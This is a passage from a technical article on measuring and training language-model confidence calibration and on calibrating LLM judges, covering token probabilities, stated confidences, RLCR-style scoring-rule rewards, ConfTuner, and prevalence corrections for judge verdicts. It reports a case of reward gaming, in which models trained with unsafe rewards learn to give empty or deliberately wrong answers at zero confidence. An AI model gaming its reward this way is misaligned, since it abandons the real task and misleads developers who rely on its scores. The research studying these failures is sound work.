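To get a token probability, a program feeds the model a prompt followed by the answer and reads off the probability of each answer token. Multiplying these probabilities gives 71% here. Longer answers tend to have lower products, so many researchers use the geometric mean instead, which is 84% for these two tokens. The calculation takes almost no compute, but many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities. The score also falls when an answer can take several forms. If the model sometimes writes "Mary Ann Evans", George Eliot's real name, the probability is split between two correct answers. Lettered options avoid this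 because each answer is then a single token. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning has usually named the answer already, so the answer's tokens get probabilities near 100% whether or not the answer is right.

Asking a model to state a probability requires only a prompt and a few extra tokens of output, so it works with any model. But ordinary training does little to make the stated probability match the model's accuracy, and many models give 90% or more after nearly every answer.

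To measure agreement, a program samples several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the most common answer appears. Generating ten answers takes ten times as much compute as generating one, and another model often has to decide which differently worded answers mean the same thing. The score is also imprecise. If a model would give some answer 80% of the time in the long run, that answer's share of ten attempts has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. More attempts reduce that noise, but they don't help when the model repeats the same misconception every time.

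A linear probe uses activations, the thousands of numbers that a model computes internally while processing text. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Finding the weights requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers labelled right or wrong. Running the probe takes little compute. Its main weakness is that weights fitted on one kind of question may not work on another.

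### Early findings

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an influential early study from the AI company Anthropic, tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the letters, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. The format mattered a great deal, and replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

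For open-ended questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer, then asked whether that answer was true and read the probability of the token "True". This avoids the problem of alternative wordings. The probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt included examples, and less so without them. Showing the model several of its own attempts before it judged one of them improved the results.

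Language models can also be trained to predict, before answering, the chance that they will answer correctly. A model trained this way on trivia could partly separate the mathematics and coding questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, but its probabilities on those questions were poorly calibrated.

Most of these models had been trained only to predict text. Chat models are trained further on human ratings of their replies, which can distort token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature adjustment corrected most of this distortion in the models they checked. But the adjustment requires token probabilities, which users of the best-known chat models often could not see.

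In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) therefore tested whether chat models could simply state a probability. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 school science questions. For the last column, the model listed four possible answers with a probability for each, and the researchers used the answer with the highest probability.

| Model | Agreement among ten answers | Stated number, one guess | Stated number, four guesses |
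|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Tian and colleagues estimated the models' probabilities from ten repeated answers, so they compared stated numbers with agreement among those answers. Using twenty answers for GPT-3.5 made little difference. Later researchers often cite this result as evidence that stated numbers are better calibrated than token probabilities, but the study didn't measure token probabilities directly.

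Asking for four guesses improved ECE much more than it improved the forecasts. After temperature scaling, GPT-4's Brier score was 0.165 with one guess and 0.185 with four, about the same as the 0.186 from agreement. All the methods did badly on questions designed around common misconceptions, where GPT-4's ECE was 0.445 for agreement and 0.350 for a single stated number.

### The same answer with a different score

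Later comparisons of stated probabilities and token probabilities reached conflicting conclusions. Kim and Kang (2026) showed one reason why in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They asked five open models, with seven to nine billion parameters, for short answers and the probability that each answer was right. They kept the answers, stated probabilities and grades fixed, and changed only the text that preceded each answer when they measured its token probability.

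In one version, that text was just the question. In another, it was the full prompt that produced the answer, including the request for a probability. The table gives averages over 20 combinations of model and dataset.

| | Average score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Token probability after the full prompt | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Stated number | the same in both comparisons | 0.70 |

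Stated numbers appeared better at separating right answers from wrong ones with the bare question, but usually worse with the full prompt. The ECE comparison was just as unstable. The average gap between the two methods was 0.304 with the bare question, and changing the prompt moved it by 0.287 on average. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the prompt also changed which method had the lower ECE, by more than sampling error could explain.

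A likely reason is that a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a sentence. It may be far more likely to begin with "The" than with "George", so "George" gets a low probability whatever the model goes on to write. Kim and Kang's other tests fit this explanation. Most of the change in AUROC appeared when they added an instruction to give only a short answer, even without asking for a probability.

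Switching to a stricter rule for counting answers as correct also moved the ECE gap, by 0.181 with the bare question but by only 0.005 with the full prompt. When models chose among lettered options instead, the prompt mattered much less and never changed which method had the better AUROC. This is encouraging for judges that return one of a few fixed labels. But a recalibration map fitted to token probabilities under one prompt did not work under another, so a developer who rewords a prompt needs to refit the map.

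Stated probabilities also had problems when Kim and Kang supplied the answer and asked the model only for the probability that it was correct. On average, the model rated correct answers just 5.6 points higher than plausible wrong answers written by another model, and it gave both answers the same probability in 46% of the pairs. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the standard form raised the probability by 11 points. The study covered short answers without prior reasoning, so models that reason first may behave differently.

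### Training with a scoring rule

Unlike prompting, training changes the model and can reward it for producing better probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a program scores each output and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers commonly train models to reason by giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this reward, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth making, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect its score.

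Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a different reward, which they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0. The second term is the Brier score. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q².

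Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected Brier penalty is then p(1 − p). The expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

The expected score rises with p, so the model maximizes it by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. If "George Eliot" has a 70% chance of being right and "Thomas Hardy" has 20%, their expected scores are 0.49 and 0.04.

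The correctness term is essential because the Brier score alone can reward a wrong answer more than a probably correct one. The 70% answer has an expected reward of −0.21, while a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which were perfectly calibrated but always wrong.

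### Why an added log score can backfire

Replacing the Brier score with another proper score doesn't always work. If the reward is correctness plus the log score, an honest report has an expected reward of

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. The model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns ln 1, or 0. The table compares the rewards for honest reports.

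| Chance of being right | Correctness − Brier | Brier penalty only | Correctness + log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.57 |
| Deliberately wrong, zero confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The log version is still proper in the sense that, once the model has chosen an answer, it does best to state the true chance that the answer is correct. But it can distort the choice of answer by scoring a wrong one above a correct one. At a stated confidence of 1%, a correct answer earns 1 + ln 0.01, or about −3.6, while a wrong one earns about −0.01.

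Damani and colleagues proved that a reward is safe if, at every stated confidence q, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR meets this condition because a correct answer earns 2q more. The log version does not, because the penalty for a correct answer with low confidence has no limit, so no fixed bonus for correctness can always outweigh it.

They also tested the theory on a toy task in which the model had to guess the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. The model could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model trained with the log score did this almost every time and got nothing right, while the one trained with RLCR was right 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On realistic questions, however, the model trained with the log score did not default to invalid answers, and it reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1%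 for RLCR.

### RLCR's results

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers often removed paragraphs the model needed, which made some questions hard or impossible to answer from the text. The model trained with RLCR answered 62.1% of the test questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for the model trained on correctness alone. The table shows how well different confidence scores worked on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

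| Training and score | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, stated number | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness only, linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correctness only, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated number | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

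After correctness-only training, the stated numbers contained no useful information, because nearly all of them were between 90% and 100%. The token probabilities were almost as badly calibrated but had the best AUROC on HotpotQA, so a recalibration map might have corrected much of their error. The probe had a fairly low ECE but barely separated right answers from wrong ones, much like Ada's constant forecast of 30%. Damani and colleagues fitted it only to the model's final layer, so other probes might do better.

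RLCR's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21 on the other datasets, which is still a large error. Averages can also hide cases where a model looks well calibrated by luck. On one set of common-sense questions, the correctness-only model was right about 90% of the time, which happened to match the 85% to 100% confidence it usually stated.

The reward improved calibration more than the prompt did. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number reduced ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without such an analysis and 0.03 with it.

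Other researchers got weaker results. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models with RLCR on mathematics and tested them on a mix of problems that included harder competition questions. ECE was between 0.16 and 0.29, compared with 0.32 to 0.40 after correctness-only training. Accuracy fell by 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, by less than 1 point for Qwen3-8B and by 7 points for a Llama model.

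Lee and Lee's own method also asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning. It adds one penalty when the answer is correct but the two confidences differ, and another when the answer is wrong but confidence in the reasoning is high. This lowered ECE to between 0.15 and 0.25 and recovered some of the lost accuracy. But the combined reward is no longer proper. If both extra penalties have the same weight as the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns the highest expected reward at a stated confidence of 40%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from lowering the stated confidence of overconfident models.

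### The same reward from a rule about abstaining

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived RLCR's reward in a different way. They began with a test whose instructions are to answer only if the model's confidence is above t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points.

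Training on this test with a different threshold for each question did not work. The threshold had little effect on the model's answers, and the model refused too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. In the next version, the model stated a confidence and a program applied the threshold afterwards. Rescaling the points and averaging the reward evenly over all thresholds gives the same formula as RLCR. This is another case of Schervish's result that a proper score is a mixture of decisions at different thresholds.

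A model with four billion parameters, trained on mathematics, solved 39.5% of 100 very hard competition problems. Its Brier score was 0.161, far better than the 0.239 it would have received for always stating 39.5%. GPT-5, a 2025 model that received no such training, solved 68%. Its Brier score of 0.208 was only slightly better than the 0.218 it would have received for always stating 68%.

The training method also produced a confidence score as a by-product. Some forms of reinforcement learning train a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. Here, that means predicting whether the answer will be right. The critic's Brier score was better than that of the stated numbers on the competition problems, at 0.141, but much worse on factual questions. The critic was also poor at locating errors in a solution, because its prediction fell when the model identified a contradiction, not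 at the earlier step that had caused it.

### A comparison of rewards

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether unsafe rewards cause problems outside toy tasks. The table shows the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions with two paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
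|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness − Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

Doubling the Brier penalty gives a deliberately wrong answer a higher expected reward than the best answer whenever the best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. With the full log score, this threshold is about 65%. Consistent with this, doubling the Brier penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. With a small weight on the log score, the threshold is only about 0.5%, and accuracy hardly changed.

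On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On HotpotQA questions with all their paragraphs, accuracy fell by less than a point, so a developer who tested only on those questions might not notice the problem.

Tan and colleagues also compared safe rewards that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. One gives a correct answer q points and a wrong one q + ln(1 − q). This is MacKay's earthquake rule with a wrong answer replacing the earthquake, and it punishes confident mistakes severely. Honest reporting earns the highest expected score under all of the strictly safe rewards they tested, but rewards that were harsher on overconfidence generally produced less confident models. This is probably because training never reaches the optimum exactly, and the reward determines which errors are penalized least.

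Training can also go badly with a reward that gives no advantage to wrong answers, such as the earthquake-style rule. On the difficult mathematics problems, the model trained with that rule solved only 33% of the easy questions, compared with 53% for the model trained on correctness alone.

### Training only the confidence

Another option is to leave the answer alone and train only the number that follows it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use the fact that, just before a model states its confidence, it assigns a probability to every number it could write. If wᵢ is the probability of writing i%, their tokenized Brier score is

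Σ wᵢ × (correctness − i/100)², summed over i from 0 to 100.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of writing "90%" and a 40% chance of writing "50%". If the answer is wrong, its average Brier score is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25, or about 0.59. If the answer is right, the score is about 0.11. The model's expected score is a weighted average of the expected scores for each number it might write, so it does best by putting all its probability on the number closest to the true chance of being right. The answer is already fixed when the program calculates the score, so the model can't gain by choosing a worse answer.

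Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, with one answer per question. Training took four minutes on four GPUs. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and four other datasets.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

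The training also raised AUROC, which a recalibration map could not have done. The Qwen model still remained badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.42 even on HotpotQA.

With RLCR and ConfTuner, the model gives only one answer, so it can't divide the remaining probability among the alternatives. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses may be acceptable, a model trained to list three diagnoses averaged 0.77 correct per case, while a single-answer RLCR model run three times averaged 0.65 and used more than twice as much text. But the three-answer model's first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The reward doesn't depend on the order of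 the answers, so the model has no incentive to put the best one first.

All of these training experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters, so they don't show how much the largest current models would benefit.

### A belief or a learned output?

Scoring rules for people are designed for a forecaster who already has a belief and needs a reason to report it honestly. Training instead changes the model until the probabilities it reports score well. The proofs behind RLCR and ConfTuner require only that each answer has some chance of being right, so they would apply equally to a formula that predicted accuracy from question length. A trained model's reported probability could therefore draw on information the model already had about its own answer, or it could be a newly learned estimate of how hard such questions usually are.

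If a model's stated probability draws on the model's own information, it should predict that model's success better than another model's. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different texts. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, but the difference was small, so much of what they had learned may be how hard questions are in general. Their predicted chances of success also rose when the prompt contained a relevant source or a useful hint, so the predictions did not depend on the question alone.

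A separate model can do well at rating another model's answers. Li and colleagues trained the small Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers, and its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own, and a slightly higher AUROC. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the separate classifier nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA, which suggests that most of the useful information was visible in the question and the written solution. RLCR was clearly better on other datasets. They suggest this may be because a single model can use the same internal representations to answer and to judge the answer.

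ConfTuner's effects also extended beyond numerical confidence. When Li and colleagues asked the Llama model for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead of a number, its AUROC was 0.651, compared with 0.572 before training. This is hard to explain if the model had learned only which digits to write after which questions.

Coherence is another test. If two answers to a question can't both be right, the model's confidence in them should add up to at most 100%. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers per question and added up the confidence in each distinct one. On HotpotQA, RLCR's totals clustered around 100%. On unfamiliar datasets they were often higher, although less so than after correctness-only training. People's beliefs can be incoherent too, but the model's confidence was less coherent on types of question it wasn't trained on, as one would expect of a learned output.

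On a set of obscure factual questions, Wu and colleagues' mathematics model had an AUROC of 0.70, up from 0.56 before training, so some ability to separate right answers from wrong ones had carried over. But it answered only 6% of the questions correctly while stating an average confidence of around 50%. Its Brier score was 0.34, whereas stating 6% every time would have scored 0.05. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration can transfer independently of knowledge. Their results support this for ranking answers, but not for the probabilities themselves, which would need a new recalibration map fitted on factual questions.

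## Calibrating language models that act as judges

An LLM judge may pick the better of two answers (a pairwise comparison), grade a single answer, often from 1 to 5, or answer a yes/no question, such as whether a solution is correct. Developers use these verdicts to rank models, filter data and provide rewards during training. They usually treat every verdict as equally reliable, although they could use calibrated confidences to decide which verdicts to accept and which to send to a person.

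### What a judge's confidence refers to

When a question has a checkable answer, as in mathematics, a judge's verdict is correct if it agrees with that answer. When the question is which of two replies people prefer, the verdict is correct if it matches a recorded human choice, and people may disagree. If 70% of people prefer the first reply, a judge that picks it should report 70% confidence that a randomly chosen rater would agree. No judge can be right more than 70% of the time on such pairs.

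Low confidence on a mathematics problem therefore means that the judge cannot identify the right answer, and a stronger judge might help. On a matter of taste, it may instead reflect disagreement among people, which would remain even with a stronger judge.

### Overconfidence on hard comparisons

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 test of 14 models on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other contains a subtle error. The researchers measured confidence by asking the model for a number, by taking the share of ten repeated verdicts that agreed, and, for eight models, by reading token probabilities. The table shows accuracy when the model stated a number, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of each method.

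| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated number | ECE, ten votes | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 0.12 | 0.13 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

GPT-4o did no better than a coin flip but was usually confident. Ten of the 14 models had a Brier score above 0.25, the score they would have received for stating 50% every time. Voting made calibration worse for nine models because a judge often repeats its mistakes.

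Four models judged 42% or fewer of the pairs correctly, well below chance, and Tian and colleagues do not explain why. If part of the set-up lowered those models' measured accuracy, it also made them look more overconfident than they are.

They also gave one model the others' verdicts, confidence levels and explanations and asked it for a final decision. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy rose to 86% and ECE fell to 0.06, compared with 80% and 0.11 for a simple majority vote. But the result depended heavily on which model made the decision. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 50%, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than it had alone.

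All of these models are now old, but *ConfidenceBench*, a July 2026 test of 15 frontier models on 200 questions, suggests that the problem has not gone away. It found that newer models were not always better calibrated and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. However, the models were answering questions themselves, not judging other answers.

### Probes trained with the Brier score

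In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (December 2025), Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues at Meta estimated a judge's confidence from its internal activations. They asked each judge to reason about a pair of answers and describe its uncertainty before giving a verdict. They then fitted a linear probe to the activations at the last token, choosing the weights that minimised the Brier score on labelled verdicts. In their comparisons, activations from the middle layers gave the best calibration, and the Brier score worked better as a training target than the log score.

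The training pairs came from the PPE dataset. One part has 12,700 pairs with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, science and coding. The other has 10,200 pairs with human preferences, in 121 languages. The researchers tested the probes on held-out PPE pairs and on two other benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench. The table shows the ECE for Llama 70B.

| Test pairs | Stated number | Vote among ten verdicts | Probe |
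|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, checkable answers | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The probe also needs only one verdict, so it uses about a tenth of the compute that voting does. Results for the other seven judges were broadly similar outside RewardBench, with some exceptions. For Qwen 32B, voting was slightly better calibrated than the probe on human preferences. For GPT-OSS-20B, voting had a lower ECE on both JudgeBench and the checkable PPE pairs, but the probe did better in both comparisons on a version of the Kuiper statistic that gives more weight to confident verdicts.

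On RewardBench, the ranking reversed. For a fine-tuned Llama 8B judge, the probe's ECE was 0.190, while that of the stated confidence was 0.007. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to RewardBench being easier. A judge that always states 95% confidence is badly overconfident on a benchmark where it is right 65% of the time, but almost perfectly calibrated on one where it is right 94% of the time. The probe was trained on harder pairs, so its probabilities were too low when most verdicts were right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found the same pattern in models answering questions, with the greatest overconfidence on difficult tests and substantial underconfidence on easy ones.

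The Meta researchers argue that caution is desirable in fields such as medicine, where wrongly trusting a verdict is harmful. But a user who needs more caution can raise the threshold for accepting a verdict, and a probability that is too low sends good verdicts to human reviewers unnecessarily.

The probes improved calibration far more than discrimination. On JudgeBench, the AUROC for Llama 70B was 0.581 with the probe and 0.580 with the stated number, where 0.5 is guessing. The probe was therefore little better at identifying which verdicts were wrong. The comparison also favours the probe because it was fitted to thousands of labelled verdicts, while the stated numbers and votes were used without adjustment. A recalibration map fitted to the stated numbers on the same labels might have closed much of the calibration gap.

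### Stated probabilities and token probabilities

Users without access to activations must choose between the other scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared two of them on 490 pairs of chatbot answers: the probability the judge stated when asked how likely answer A was to be better than answer B, and the token probability of "A" compared with "B". Landesberg sorted the reports into five bins and found an average gap between reported probabilities and observed frequencies of 0.12 for the stated probabilities and 0.27 for the token probabilities.

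Unlike ECE, this average counts every bin equally, however few cases it contains. Most of the token probabilities were below 20% or above 80%, and the errors in those two bins were 0.29 and 0.37, so weighting by the number of cases would probably have made the token probabilities look even worse. In the top bin, the token probabilities averaged 98%, but answer A was better only 61% of the time. The stated probabilities in the top bin averaged 88%, and A was better 76% of the time. The stated probabilities were much less useful in the middle of the range, where A was better in 53% of the cases rated 40–60% but in only 46% of those rated 60–80%.

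A better-calibrated confidence score can still be less informative. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested four open models as judges on three sets of human preferences. The models' stated confidence scores had a lower ECE than their token probabilities in 10 of the 12 combinations. But the stated scores had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50, so they were no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, while the token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.80. With labelled verdicts, the token probabilities would have been the better starting point for these judges, because a recalibration map could have corrected their scale.

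### Moving a calibrated judge to a new task

A recalibration map that works on one task may fail on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, fitted maps for 13 judges on one type of task, such as mathematics, and applied them to another, such as summarisation. Across 1,176 transfers, they looked for signs that a map would fail.

Calibration can fail completely on the second task without the natural warning sign, a difference in accuracy between the two tasks. For example, a judge might rate half of all answers 75% likely to be correct and the other half 25%. Both figures are right on the first task. On the second, 25% of the answers rated 75% are correct, as are 75% of those rated 25%, so every report is wrong by 50 points. The accuracy gap is still zero, because half of the answers are correct on each task. Afrin and Shihab also proved that, without further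 assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled examples.

A few labels from the new task helped more. Platt scaling fitted on the old task did harm in 34% of transfers, while temperature scaling fitted to 16 labelled examples from the new task did harm in 9%. These percentages are rough because each task had only 40 questions and most of the judges were small, but the advice to collect some labels from the new task does not depend on the exact percentages.

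### Correcting a judged rate

Sometimes a developer needs only a total, such as the share of a model's answers that are faulty. An estimate of it can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong, provided that the developer knows how often the judge makes each type of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of faulty answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. If θ is the true share of faulty answers, then

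flagged share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to language models. Suppose a judge flags 5% of answers and has 90% sensitivity and 96% specificity. The true share of faulty answers is then

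(0.05 + 0.96 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.01/0.86, or about 1.2%.

In a set of 10,000 answers, about 116 are faulty. The judge flags 105 of them, along with 395 of the 9,884 sound answers. The correction recovers the total of 116, but it does not identify which of the 500 flags are right. Only 21% of them are, so a developer who deleted every flagged answer would mostly delete sound ones.

The result is very sensitive to the specificity. The true share would be 3.4% if the specificity were 98%, and zero if it were 95%. An estimate of the specificity based on 200 sound answers could easily be wrong by two points. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about rare policy violations, for which false alarms cause most of the error in the judged rate.

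If a judge flags a smaller share of answers than its false-alarm rate, the correction formula gives a negative share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The researchers therefore set the corrected share to zero whenever the judge called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar.

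A judge that misses most faults creates the opposite risk. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of known types of fault. If such a judge flagged 10% of the conversations, the true share with faults could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's exact sensitivity and specificity. In one case the judge flagged nothing, which is almost no evidence of what the true share was.

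### When the correction is worth using

Estimating sensitivity and specificity requires human labels, which the developer could instead use to measure the share of faulty answers directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when using the judge gives a better estimate than measuring directly, assuming the judge can label unlimited answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even when half of the answers are faulty. If both are 95%, the judge helps only when the true share of faulty answers is between about 6% and 94%.

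The judge in the worked example falls outside the useful range. Using the same number of human labels on a random sample of answers would give an estimate with less than half the standard error. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on a set of chatbot comparisons, and none beat direct human labelling, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini did beat direct human labelling on an easier benchmark.

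The correction also assumes that the judge makes each type of mistake at the same rate on the labelled answers as on the new ones. The share of faulty answers can differ between the two sets, which is an advantage over some other methods. But the assumption can fail when a developer compares two models, because one model's mistakes may be harder for the judge to spot.

Two hypothetical models each give faulty answers 20% of the time. A judge catches 90% of the first model's faults but only 60% of the second's, and it wrongly flags 5% of sound answers from both. It therefore flags 22% of the first model's answers and 16% of the second's. A developer who measured the judge's error rates on the first model and used them to correct both flag rates would estimate a fault rate of 20% for the first model and about 13% for the second, although the true rate is 20% for both.

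In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found differences of this kind on university-level biology questions. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which was 0.09 for one judge's verdicts on Gemma 3 and 0.38 for its verdicts on Qwen 2.5. When this number is close to zero, small mistakes in the error rates cause large errors in the corrected estimate. In the most severe case, reusing one set of error rates gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. On mathematics questions, a stronger judge had values of 0.64 and 0.67, which made sharing the error rates much safer. Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model before deciding whether to share them.

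### Quantile matching for grades

Judges that grade from 1 to 5 are often stricter or more lenient than people. Quantile matching adjusts their grades so that the overall distribution resembles the human one. It replaces each of the judge's grades with the human grade at the same position in the ranking. If F_J(j) is the share of the judge's grades at or below j, and F_H is the same function for human grades, the new grade is

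g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j)).

The table shows an example with 100 answers graded by both.

| Grade | Judge's count | Judge's running share | Human count | Human running share | Judge's grade becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 5 | 5% | – |
| 2 | 5 | 5% | 10 | 15% | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 15% | 35 | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 35 | 50% | 30 | 80% | 3 |
| 5 | 50 | 100% | 20 | 100% | 5 |

The judge's 4 becomes a 3 because half of the judge's grades are 4 or lower and half of the human grades are 3 or lower. All 50 of the judge's 5s stay 5s, although people gave only 20, because the method provides no way to identify which ones deserve a 4.

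*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, November 2026) compared 17 adjustment methods on five datasets with more than 62,000 grades from four judges, including GPT-5. Quantile matching reproduced the distribution of human grades best and ranked first overall. Adjustment also narrowed the gap in error between smaller and larger judges. But the median rank correlation between judge and human grades stayed at 0.494 after adjustment. Landesberg saw the same limit when choosing between answers to one prompt, where isotonic regression raised the share of pairs that a judge ordered correctly only from 66.3% to 66.5%.

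Quantile matching uses the distributions of judge and human grades without pairing the grades given to the same answer. A judge that grades at random could therefore match the human distribution perfectly after adjustment and still be useless. The adjusted grade is also not a probability. To estimate the probability that a person would give an answer at least a 4, one can instead fit a recalibration map to that yes/no outcome.

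### Letting the judge abstain

A judge can also leave uncertain cases to a person. A simple rule is to accept only verdicts with at least 90% confidence, but this rule accepts too many if the judge is overconfident. On one set of human preferences, Badshah and colleagues found that such a rule accepted 81–95% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and that 18–25% of the accepted verdicts were wrong.

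SCOPE first asks the judge to compare each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, because many judges favor an answer for its position. If the judge gives one answer a 90% chance of being better in one order and a 20% chance in the other, the average is 55%, which correctly reflects doubt. SCOPE then turns this average into an uncertainty score that is highest at 50%.

It then chooses a cutoff using verdicts with known human preferences. For a target error rate of 10%, it takes the loosest cutoff that satisfies

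errors ≤ 0.1 × accepted verdicts − 1.

If 200 labelled verdicts fall within the cutoff, at most 19 may be wrong. If no cutoff passes, the judge abstains on everything. The table shows how many verdicts SCOPE accepted with this target.

| Preference data | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 25% | 54% |
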